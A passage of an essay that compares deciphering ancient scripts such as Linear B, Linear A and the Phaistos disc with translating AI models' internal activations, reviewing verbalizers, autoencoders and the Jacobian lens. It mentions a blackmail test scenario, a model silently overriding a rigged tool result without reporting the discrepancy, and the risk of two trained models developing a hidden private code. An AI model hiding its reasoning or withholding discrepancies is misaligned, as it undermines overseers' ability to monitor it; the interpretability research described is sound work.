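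More text removes the ambiguity. Suppose the sender continues with the same key, and the next five letters are GFSOX. The first key gives RIVER BANKS and the second gives WATER GSLKS, so the eavesdropper can discard the second. Shannon estimated that a Vigenère cipher needs about two letters of text for each letter of the key, or about ten here.

He also drew a practical rule from the formula. A proposed solution is trustworthy if it works on much more text than the unicity distance. If it has been tried only on about that much text or less, it is "highly suspicious", like the messages that enthusiasts have found in Shakespeare's plays and attributed to Francis Bacon.

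### When nobody knows the language

Shannon's eavesdropper knows that the message is in English, so she can rule out wrong keys by using her knowledge of which strings of letters are likely. If she doesn't know the type of cipher, Shannon counts the type as part of the key. A scholar facing an ancient script in an unknown language could try to count the language as part of the key too, but this makes the key much larger, and the scholar no longer knows which strings are likely.

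In her 1974 book *Archaeological Decipherment*, Elizabeth Barber developed a way to calculate how much text is needed to decipher each type of script. In a comment reprinted in Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), she says that with less text than this, "one can neither prove NOR DISPROVE any purported decipherment". Her main example is Linear A, which people on Crete used from about 1800 to 1450 BC. There is barely enough Linear A text to prove a decipherment if its language is related to one we know, and not enough if it is unrelated.

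Taken literally, the second half of her claim is too strong. We can disprove the reading of WNAIW as WATER if we know the cipher is a simple substitution. We can also reject a reading that gives the same sign a different sound whenever that is convenient. But below the threshold, nobody can choose between the readings that survive such checks.

### Linear B before anyone could pronounce it

Linear B is a later script from Crete and mainland Greece. Arthur Evans dug up the first tablet at Knossos, on Crete, in 1900. Thousands more followed, but most remained unpublished for half a century. In 1939 Carl Blegen found about 600 tablets and fragments at Pylos on the mainland. His student Emmett Bennett completed a study of their signs in 1947 and published a full transcription in 1951, which Antigone's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024) calls a major stimulus to the eventual decipherer. *Greek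 Records in the Minoan Script* attributes the failure of earlier solutions mostly to a lack of material, since the last of the known inscriptions were published only in spring 1952.

Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, thought it was a mistake to start by guessing the language. She recorded how often each sign occurred, where it came in a word and which signs it came next to, eventually filling 40 notebooks and 180,000 index cards. In papers from 1945 and 1946, she showed that many words had changing endings, as Latin words do.

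Comparing word endings can suggest which signs share sounds, even when no one can pronounce them. If Latin were written with one sign for each syllable, "to the master" would be *do-mi-no* and "of the master" would be *do-mi-ni*. Someone who couldn't read the signs could still see that the two words differ only in the last one. She could guess that *no* and *ni* share a consonant, because the stem of the word runs into its last syllable. If *a-mi-co* and *a-mi-ci* ("friend") alternate in the same way, then *no* and *co* probably share a vowel. In 1948 Kober published a grid of ten Linear B signs arranged by shared consonants and vowels, without assigning a sound to any of them.

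Michael Ventris, an English architect, built larger grids. A grid helps because it greatly reduces the number of possible keys. Suppose a script has 60 signs, one for each pairing of 12 consonants with 5 vowels. Without a grid, there are 60! ways to match signs to syllables, or about 272 bits. With a complete and correct grid, the decipherer only has to match consonants to rows and vowels to columns, which leaves 12! × 5! possibilities, or about 36 bits. Ventris's grids were incomplete, but a guess about one sign still constrained many others, so a wrong guess would soon cause problems elsewhere.

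Ventris noticed that some groups of signs appeared only on the Cretan tablets and guessed that they were the names of Cretan places. The names gave him the sounds of some signs, and he used the grid to work out the sounds of others. The resulting words looked like Greek. He had not been hoping for Greek, because he had suspected since 1940 that the language was related to Etruscan.

Accounts differ on when Ventris deciphered Linear B because they refer to different events. On 1 June 1952 he sent a small group of scholars a note arguing that the tablets were in Greek. On 18 June he wrote to Bennett, "I think I've deciphered Linear B", and set out some of the spelling rules. He announced the result on BBC radio on 1 July. At that point he had sound values for only about two thirds of the signs, according to Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*. He could already read the Greek words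 for shepherd, potter and bronzesmith.

Most scholars were sceptical. John Chadwick, a Cambridge classicist who soon became Ventris's collaborator, at first thought it preposterous that the tablets were in Greek. Bennett worried that the argument might be circular. Ventris had worked out his sound values from the same tablets he then read with them, and he had not tried them on anything new, so he could have adjusted the values until Greek came out.

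### The tripod tablet

Blegen's excavators found the tablet later used to answer Bennett, now called PY Ta 641, in two pieces at Pylos. They found the first on 4 June 1952, three days after Ventris's note, and the second on 10 June. It was coated in lime, and the excavators locked it in a box and sent it to Athens in late July. It was not clean enough to read until 1953, which some accounts give as the year of its discovery. Blegen then tried Ventris's values on it, and on 16 May 1953 he sent Ventris a copy and asked, "Is coincidence excluded?"

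The tablet is an inventory of vessels. Each entry has a description in syllables, followed by a picture of the vessel and a number.

| Reading with Ventris's values | Translation | Picture and number |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | tripods | Three-legged cauldron, 2 |
| *ti-ri-po* | tripod | Three-legged cauldron, 1 |
| *di-pa me-zo-e qe-to-ro-we* | larger vessel with four handles | Vessel with four handles, 1 |
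| *di-pa-e me-zo-e ti-ri-o-we-e* | larger vessels with three handles | Vessel with three handles, 2 |
| *di-pa me-wi-jo a-no-we* | smaller vessel without handles | Vessel with no handles, 1 |

The drawings on the tablet gave a check on the readings that was independent of Ventris, because anyone can count the handles on a drawing without knowing Greek. The grammar also fits the numbers. The tablet has *ti-ri-po* beside a 1 and *ti-ri-po-de* beside a 2, and *di-pa* becomes *di-pa-e* when there are two vessels.

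It also mattered that Blegen was the only person who had seen the tablet when he applied the values, and that Ventris had fixed them without it. This strongly influenced Sterling Dow of Harvard, an early sceptic. Tracy (2018), in *The Acceptance of the Greek Solution for Linear B*, gives Blegen and Dow much of the credit for convincing scholars in North America. According to one account, the tablet changed Dow's mind in October 1952, which can't be right because nobody could read it until the following year. By April 1954, when Dow and Ventris both wrote about the decipherment in *The New York Times*, most English-speaking scholars accepted it.

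### Beattie's objections

Arthur Beattie, a classicist at Edinburgh who had taught Chadwick, did not accept Ventris's decipherment. In 1956 he conceded that the tripod tablet had probably convinced more scholars than anything else, but argued that the match was due to chance. Ventris's spelling rules allowed several pronunciations for each sign. If each sign can be read in five ways, a four-sign word can be read in 625 ways, and someone looking for Greek will probably find some among them.

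This is a reasonable worry about any flexible method of translation. Chadwick replied the next year, partly by appealing to how quickly and unanimously scholars had accepted the decipherment. That is weak evidence, because scholars can all be wrong together. The tablet is much better evidence. Loose spelling rules make it easy to find some Greek word in a group of signs, but not to find the word for "four-handled" beside a vessel with four handles, "three-handled" beside one with three, and "without handles" beside one with none.

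In 1958 Beattie alleged that Ventris had secretly seen the tablet before he finished his decipherment. Blegen replied that it had been locked away until late July 1952, after Ventris had announced his solution, and had been illegible until 1953. In 1959 Beattie claimed instead that Ventris, who had died three years earlier, had seen a similar tablet and destroyed it. No evidence could have refuted that claim, just as no evidence can persuade an observer who insists that the taxi agent believes every camera feed is fake.

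Some German-speaking scholars disputed the decipherment of Linear B until the early 1990s, and it is still unfinished. Judson counts nearly a sixth of the signs as lacking a secure value, mostly because they are so rare. Nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that *ti-ri-po-de* means tripods. Refusing to ascribe any belief to a model until someone has read its whole internal code sets a standard that the decipherment of Linear B has never met.

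### One disc and many readings

The Phaistos disc is a clay object about 16 centimetres across that Luigi Pernier found in a Cretan palace in July 1908. Altuntaş (2026), writing for the news site Arkeonews, reports that it bears 241 stamped impressions of 45 different signs, running in a spiral on each side.

At first sight, Shannon's formula makes this look like plenty. There are 45! ways to match 45 signs to 45 syllables, or about 186 bits. If we knew the language, and half of what each sign could carry were redundant, the unicity distance would be

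186 / (0.5 × 5.5) ≈ 68 signs,

less than a third of what is on the disc. But we don't know the language. A decipherer who may choose one, reconstruct words for it that appear in no other text and bend the spelling where necessary has far more than 186 bits of freedom, and 241 signs can't use it all up.

People have read the Phaistos disc in very different ways. Barber's favourite decipherment is a "double hymn to Zeus and the Minotaur". According to a reader of Language Log, Chadwick quoted another with the line "supreme – of the eggs the white". Protothema's *The Phaistos Disc reveals its secrets* (2018) covers the linguist Gareth Owens, who reads the disc using the sound values of Linear B. Buxton's *The Phaistos Disk* (2026) announces a lecture on a team that used methods inspired by codebreaking and may have deciphered it. One of these decipherments may be right, but there is no second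 disc to test them on, and Altuntaş reports that none has gained wide acceptance.

Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne was more careful in a 2026 study. He started with 15 signs on the disc that resemble signs in Linear A and borrowed their sounds. He then looked for values for the other 30 that would make the disc as much like Linear A as possible. With those values, 108 of the 115 different pairs of neighbouring signs within words (94%) also occur in Linear A. He chose the values to produce this match, so it is weaker confirmation than it seems, and he says himself that it isn't a decipherment. It does show that the disc could be in the language of Linear A, but his 2018 study is better evidence that it is. That study compared how signs combine within words, without assigning them sounds, and found that the disc resembled Linear A but not the Greek of Linear B.

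One way to judge such methods is to try them on a script that has already been deciphered. *Investigations into the languages behind Cretan Hieroglyphic and Linear A* includes a control experiment that treats Cypriot Syllabic as undeciphered, ignoring the known sounds of its signs.

### Claims made with the help of AI

Scholars can pronounce much of Linear A but understand very little of it. Many of its signs closely resemble signs in Linear B and probably had similar sounds. Most of the texts are inventories, so their general purpose is clear.

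AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) reports that Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, believes Linear A records a Semitic language ancestral to biblical Hebrew. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build software for searching the known texts and testing hypotheses. The key step was reading sign 301, whose sound was unknown, as *na*. The sign occurs in the first word of a formula that recurs in prayers from five sanctuaries, and with this reading the word appears to come from a root meaning "to dwell". He then proposed values for 40 signs, 13 of them previously unknown, and compiled a lexicon of 408 words.

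In June 2026, experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work, according to the article, whose writer knows Di Mino socially. The press does not seem to have reported a verdict from specialists since then, and Altuntaş still described Linear A as undeciphered in December.

Barber thinks a Semitic language would be one of the hardest to prove for Linear A. Semitic roots consist of consonants, and the vowels around them change with the grammar, whereas each Linear A sign stands for a consonant and a vowel together. Treating the vowels as flexible makes it easier to match a word to a root. Cyrus Gordon also argued for a Semitic language in 1957 and persuaded few of his colleagues.

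Di Mino says that his work also gives sounds to five unread signs in Linear B. This is potentially a good check, because scholars can see whether the new sounds produce sensible Greek. But those signs are unread largely because they are so rare, so there may be few words to check. A new Linear A inscription would be a better test. *Longest Known Linear A Inscription* (languagehat, 2025) reports a text of about 119 signs on an ivory object from Knossos. Since it was public before Di Mino began work in January 2026, it could serve as a test only if he did not use it. Otherwise he will have to publish his sound values and wait for the next find.

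A second claim was soon tested more directly. On 24 November 2026, Siva Raj, a data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator had used Claude to read nearly two thirds of the inscriptions of the Indus civilisation, which flourished over 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwest India. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) explains that the inscriptions are typically about five signs long, that their language is unknown, and that some researchers think the signs may be emblems rather than writing.

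Raj assumed that most signs stand for whole words. His method is to identify what a sign depicts, such as a fish, find the word for it in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and check which language's personal names best fit the seals. Tamil fit best. As a control, he scrambled the signs and ran the comparison again. This is a sensible way to test whether sign order matters, but it can't establish that the language is Tamil. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, ran Raj's code with Japanese and found that the same seal could also be "read" in that language. Nobody thinks the Indus people spoke Japanese, so a fit with Tamil is poor evidence that they spoke Tamil.

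AI lets an amateur test thousands of readings in an afternoon, but it doesn't reduce the number of wrong readings that would fit a short text. It may even make the problem worse, since someone who searches faster will find attractive coincidences sooner. AI also makes checks like Garlapati's easy, and a decipherer could run them before announcing anything.

### Zender's five conditions

Language Log's *Undeciphered writing systems* (2026) quotes Marc Zender, an anthropologist at Tulane University, who lists five things that decipherment depends on. The last, which he calls constraint, is a crucial clue such as a bilingual inscription.

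| Condition | Linear B in 1952 | Linear A | Phaistos disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known type of script | Signs for syllables, with pictures and numbers | Much the same | Probably signs for syllables |
| Enough text | Thousands of tablets | Hundreds of distinct words, mostly in inventories | 241 impressions |
| Known language | Greek, though nobody knew it | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cultural context | Palace records and Cretan place names | Inventories and prayers | A Cretan palace, purpose disputed |
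| Constraint | Pictures beside the words | Sounds borrowed from Linear B | Nothing that scholars agree on |

Zender says that scripts meeting none of these conditions will remain undeciphered, and that scripts with only partial support will never be as well understood as scholars would like. The conditions are more useful for explaining a success than for predicting one. Before June 1952, most scholars would have said that Linear B failed the language condition, and Ventris was still looking to Etruscan for a related language. Linear B also had no bilingual text, but the pictures on the tripod tablet served a similar purpose.

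### What carries over to reading a model

Unlike archaeologists, researchers who study AI models can generate as much text as they want. If the taxi agent writes "B7" in its log, an engineer can send it on ten thousand more trips and see when the code appears. The engineer can also arrange pairs of trips that differ in a single detail, whereas Kober could only hope to find comparable pairs among her index cards.

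Shannon showed that if every string in a language is equally likely, an eavesdropper can collect coded messages forever without reaching a unique solution, because no wrong key produces nonsense. A model that learned to reason in a very compressed shorthand might come close to this condition. But someone who knows what a few of the messages were about can break even a perfectly compressed code, and an engineer can often arrange to know that.

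An engineer can test a proposed reading of an AI agent's code by intervening. An archaeologist cannot show a Mycenaean scribe a three-handled jar, ask him to describe it in writing, then break off a handle and ask again. But if "B7" is thought to mean that the short road is blocked, the engineer can block the road and see whether "B7" appears in the agent's log. He can also change the code in the agent's memory and see whether it takes a different road. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on a model trained on Othello. When they edited its internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed.

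The tripod tablet's value as evidence depended on a held-out test, meaning a test on material that played no part in producing the reading. Researchers can run such tests whenever they like, and the history of Linear B suggests how. The engineer should write down what he thinks "B7" means and then stop adjusting it. A colleague should use that translation to say which of last week's trips met a blocked road before checking the traffic records. The translation should also be precise enough to fail. If "B7" means "something about the journey", it will fit every trip, which is the strongest form of Beattie's objection. Finally, the engineer should run his method on a log with shuffled codes to see whether it finds meanings there too.

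Traffic records can be used to check a decipherment, as the pictures were, but they exist only for some kinds of claim. Anthropic could check its verbalizer's phrase about a white jacket against the text, but no record shows whether Claude suspected that the blackmail scenario was a set-up. For claims like that, the closest equivalent to a bilingual inscription is a model in which researchers have planted a goal themselves.

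### What does not carry over

Ventris could recognise his solution because he already knew Greek. If the tablets had been in a language with no known relatives, the same grid would have given him words he could pronounce but not understand, which is roughly the situation with Linear A today. A model's activations may not contain anything like a human language. They aren't made of symbols from a fixed alphabet, so there is no |*P*| to put into Shannon's formula, and nobody knows how to count the possible keys.

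Shannon saw part of this difficulty. His method requires the eavesdropper to judge in advance which messages are likely, and he remarked that for an intercepted communication between "Martian invaders" her estimates might be too uncertain to mean anything. The principle of charity can supply those estimates, but they are only as good as the assumption that the system resembles us. Illegible chains of thought are more promising than activations, because they consist of tokens and come from models that learned to write from human text. Even so, the strange passages might not be language at all, just as the Indus signs might turn out to be emblems. Interpreters could also fail to recognize real language, as the late recognition of Maya writing shows.

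A model's code can also change, unlike Linear B. The tablets at Pylos have stayed the same since a fire destroyed the palace there around 1180 BC and baked them hard. When a company retrains a model, the same pattern of numbers may come to stand for something else. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the representations of a disputed topic reversed during a single conversation, without any retraining.

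Unlimited text is less useful if the code keeps changing. If a cipher clerk picks a new key every 15 letters, an eavesdropper may collect thousands of letters without ever having 25 in the same key. Likewise, an engineer can pool the taxi agent's logs from before and after an update only if he has checked that "B7" still means what it did. If the company updates the agent every month, he will need to repeat the held-out test after each update, using trips made since then.

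## How a model's internal states are translated into text

An engineer can compare the taxi agent's log with the traffic records to work out what "B7" means. Activations rarely come with such records, and nobody can read activations as fluently as English. Researchers can still translate them into readable text, and since 2017 they have proposed several definitions of a correct translation. A translation can meet some of these definitions and still mislead its reader.

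### Messages that produce the same belief

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied a small version of this problem. They trained pairs of software agents to play cooperative games. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to cross the same junction without colliding. The agents learned to coordinate by sending each other lists of 64 numbers, a private language that Andreas and colleagues called "neuralese". The cars might have been reporting their exact positions or announcing when they entered and left the junction, since either would prevent a crash.

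Machine translation usually learns from texts that exist in both languages, but there were none here. Pairing messages from the same situation wouldn't have solved the problem, because a human driver and an agent might choose to mention different things.

The researchers compared what each message would lead a listener to believe. Let *s* be the speaker's situation, *c* what the listener can already see, and *z* the message. A listener who knows how speakers choose their messages can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each situation is:

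*β*(*s* | *z*, *c*) = *p*(*z* | *s*) *p*(*s*, *c*) / Σ *p*(*z* | *s*′) *p*(*s*′, *c*),

where the sum runs over every situation *s*′ that the speaker might be in. To score a possible translation *z*′, they measured how far the beliefs it produces are from the beliefs that *z* produces:

*q*(*z*, *z*′) = E[ Σ *β*(*s* | *z*, *c*) · log( *β*(*s* | *z*, *c*) / *β*(*s* | *z*′, *c*) ) ].

The sum runs over situations and is zero if the two messages produce identical beliefs. E averages over the cases in which speakers are likely to use these messages. The best translation has the lowest *q*.

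One of their examples has three shapes: a large hexagon, a small shape with many sides, and a large shape with few sides. One language has a name for each shape. The other has only two words, "many" and "few". A listener who hears "hexagon" is certain which shape the speaker means. If all three shapes are equally common, a listener who hears "many" gives the hexagon a probability of ½, so translating "hexagon" as "many" scores log 2, or one bit. "Few" rules out the hexagon and scores infinity. "Many" has the lower score, so it is the better translation.

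If the listener has to pull one lever for a large shape and another for a small one, the translation "few" would make her pull the correct lever every time, because the only shape with few sides is large. But it would also give her a false belief about which shape the speaker had in mind. Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve beliefs because they wanted translations to help people understand the agents as well as cooperate with them.

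The formula also penalises translations that are more specific than the original. Translating "many" as "hexagon" scores infinity, because "hexagon" rules out the small shape that the speaker might have meant.

Preserving beliefs also limits how much reward the players can lose through translation. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and *q* is at most *D* (using natural logarithms), a listener who acts sensibly on the translation will lose at most √(2*D*) on average, compared with a listener who knows the original language. A *D* of 0.005 gives a maximum loss of 0.1. For "hexagon" and "many", *D* is 0.69 and the limit is 1.18, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed 1, as in the lever example.

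In the driving game, the method did only slightly better than guessing. A simulated human listener had to decide which of two situations a translated message came from. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 77% for messages written by human drivers. The method also needs a model of the situations a speaker could be in and a stock of human phrases to choose from. That is manageable for two cars at a junction, but nobody can list everything an activation in a chatbot might be about.

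### From an activation to English and back

The verbalizer that Anthropic applied to its blackmail test doesn't need such a list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judge a description by whether another model can use it to rebuild the activation. An autoencoder is a system that learns to compress something and then restore it, and in this case the compressed version is a piece of English text. The system works in four steps:

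1. The researchers run a text through the model they want to study and save an activation, *h*, usually from about two thirds of the way through the layers.
2. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the same model, receives *h* inside a fixed prompt, in a place where the embedding of a word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages describing *h*, in under 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer *h* came from, reads the description and produces its own version of the activation, *ĥ*.
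4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error, *L* = E[‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²]. To get the error for one activation, you subtract *ĥ* from *h* number by number, square the differences and add them up.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

The researchers report the results as the fraction of variance explained:

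FVE = 1 − *L* / E[‖*h* − *h̄*‖²],

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if activations differ from the average by 0.5 (in squared distance) and from their reconstructions by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The systems trained on three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

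The formula for *L* does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. A plain copy of the model has not been trained on activations in place of words, so it outputs nonsense when given one. In some early experiments that started from plain copies, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at random points and listed the features that a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The warm start alone brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discouraged large changes from the way the verbalizer wrote after the warm start.

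The warm start keeps the descriptions in English, but it also means the verbalizer learned to describe activations from another model's guesses. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces biases they haven't studied carefully. They found that the descriptions became more informative with further training. On five tests where they could work out in advance what an activation should contain, scores generally rose with the FVE, though on one test they rose only from 83% to 86%.

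### Changing a rabbit to a mouse

Researchers can check a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line ending in "starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

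The mention of "rabbit" in the description doesn't show that the model had planned its rhyme. The verbalizer might have inferred the word from the line about grabbing a carrot, as a human reader might. To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse."

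The edit worked about half the time. In other runs the model wrote phrases like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", which suggests that the edit had disturbed its plan without fully replacing it. When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

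The result could also arise simply because adding anything derived from the word "mouse" makes a model more likely to write "mouse". The researchers accept that this could explain the rhyme. It explains a later edit less well. When they changed "reward" to "penalty", the model switched from even numbers to odd ones, although the edited text didn't mention odd numbers.

The edited description also contained the invented phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Although it was wrong about the text, it was right about the rabbit, so one obvious mistake is not enough reason to discard a whole description.

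### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user who wrote in English and mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused this, because the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before the model reached that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a possible Russian speaker writing in a second language.

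Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in five conversations, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each one, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the new language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

The researchers suspected a fault in the training data. If someone had translated the prompts of foreign-language conversations into English but forgotten to translate the replies, the model would have learned to look for signs of a user's "real" language. They later found training examples of this kind. The data might have contained none, so this was a real test of the hypothesis.

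The discovery confirms where the habit came from, but it doesn't fully confirm that the model has the belief the descriptions ascribe to it. The same faulty data could have trained the model to connect certain English phrasings with Russian replies without representing anything about who the user is. Researchers could test for the belief by asking the model to guess where the user grew up, or by seeing whether it recommends Russian-language services, since a belief about the user should affect more than the language of the reply.

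In another case, the researchers checked the descriptions against a separate method. They gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on its own figure. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not been planning to deceive anyone.

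### Errors in the descriptions

The verbalizer produces many false statements about the text that the model is processing, and they don't become rarer with training. For example, it described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that didn't appear in the text. Most of the false statements were similarly wrong in detail but related to the subject.

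Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the claims from each description and check them against the text. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about specific details such as quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. This would make sense if the verbalizer fills gaps with guesses, because the subject of a text affects many activations in a row, while a false detail recurs only if the verbalizer invents it again each time. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and puts little weight on single claims.

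Repetition is a weaker safeguard against bias in the verbalizer itself, because a verbalizer that learned to favor a certain kind of thought during its warm start could report it at every token. The researchers also note that they could check only claims about the text, so they don't know whether recurring claims about the model's reasoning are also more likely to be true.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor might also develop a private code. Since they train together, the verbalizer could learn to pass on information through, say, the order of its passages, while the words described something else. To test for this, the researchers rewrote the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the losses didn't grow during training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences,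 or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove ordinary content. The researchers found little evidence of a private code, though they think one would probably appear with enough further training.

This test would not detect a consistent mistranslation. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "mouse" for every state about rabbits and "rabbit" for every state about mice, and the reconstructor learned the same swap. The reconstructions would still be perfect, even if the descriptions were translated into French. The rhyme experiment would expose the swap, because editing the description towards mice would push the model towards rabbits.

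### Words that a model is ready to say

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into a list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The lens does not use a verbalizer.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the model's final layer would change if someone slightly changed a number in an earlier activation. The researchers calculated these tables for a thousand varied prompts, including the effects on later positions in the text, and took the average for each layer *ℓ*:

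*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *ℓ*, position *t*)], with *t*′ at or after *t*.

The method reads an activation by multiplying it by *J*ₗ. It then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does with its own final activation. The highest-scoring tokens are the translation.

Averaging over many prompts removes the effects that depend on a particular prompt. If a user has asked the model to say "yes" whenever an animal is a mammal, a state that represents a whale will make the model more likely to say "yes". That effect should largely disappear in an average over a thousand unrelated prompts, leaving the state's general tendency to make the model say "whale".

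The lens can detect ideas that don't appear in the model's output. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word in a range of layers was "orange". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

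At any moment, only about 25 of these word directions are strongly active. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can account for, and they found that this part has an outsized influence on what the model can report. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, it named soccer, but it named rugby after they swapped the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction.

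The researchers then separated the part of the model's representation of a concept that lies in the J-space, typically 6–7% of its variance, from the rest. Swapping the J-space part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength. The 5% effect disappeared when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

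When researchers inserted the concept "lightning" into the model's J-space while it was reading a user's message, the word appeared in the reply only where the model named the thought that someone might have implanted. Inserting a concept into the J-space therefore doesn't simply make the model output the word regardless of context.

Much of what a model does seems not to depend on the J-space. In a companion post, Anthropic reports that a model without its J-space still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex abilities. A model may also be using an idea when the word for it doesn't appear in the lens. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it was asked for the next word, it correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared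 in the lens while the model was still reading the passage.

These results also make the FVE harder to interpret. If 6–7% of the variance in a concept's representation can determine what a model reports, a description with an FVE of 0.7 could in principle miss the part of the activation that matters most, so it doesn't necessarily contain 70% of what the model is thinking.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text also distort the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning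 more reliably than the original.

Unlike the verbalizer, a fixed calculation can't make up a quotation about a white jacket. But its output is a list of words, so it has the problem that Chalmers raised about "kill" and "humans". The verbalizer writes whole sentences, which would solve that problem if they were reliable.

### Whose knowledge is in the translation?

A verbalizer is itself a language model, with its own store of facts about the world. If it reads an activation and writes that the United States uses the dollar, that fact may have come from the activation, or the activation may have encoded only "United States" and the verbalizer supplied the rest. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first published in 2025. They define privileged information as information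 that researchers can get from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

Li and colleagues studied two older methods that answer questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary model, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model for the task. They compared both with a model that saw only the original text and the question. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, LIT and the text-only model both averaged 64% with a Llama model, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With a Ministral model, the text-only model did best. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the original text from the activations. Another model could answer most of the questions about as well as LIT by reading the recovered text.

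So the usual tests could not show that a verbalizer had learned anything about the target model. Li and colleagues designed a better test. They invented people, gave each one details such as a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and trained the target model on their biographies. The verbalizer had never read the biographies, so it could find the answers only in the target model's activations.

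| What the target model had learned | LIT's accuracy on a person's country | Accuracy of the text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit the stereotypes attached to a name | 72% | 36% |
| The same details, shuffled among the people | 3% | 2% |
| Made-up names with made-up details | 0% | 0% |

The names helped the verbalizer reach 72%, but they no longer help in the second row, where the details were shuffled. There, its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target model had learned. When Li and colleagues taught the made-up biographies to the verbalizer but not to the target, LIT still gave the correct details between 12% and 45% of the time. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but a faithful translator would not have named the details at all.

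Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders, a newer method with two advantages. First, its verbalizer isn't given a question, which could hint at what the researcher expects to find. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into question-answering models, rewording a question could change the scores by 10%. Second, the 500-token limit prevents a verbalizer from copying out a long text in full, although it sometimes quotes sentences from it.

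But the autoencoder's verbalizer is no better protected against relying on its own knowledge. It starts as a copy of the target, so the two know nearly the same things, and a correct description could come from the verbalizer's knowledge or the target's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer's inferences could go beyond the activation. They also say that a model with access to the full text would probably score well on all five of their tests, so the tests can show that the descriptions improve with training but not that they contain privileged information.

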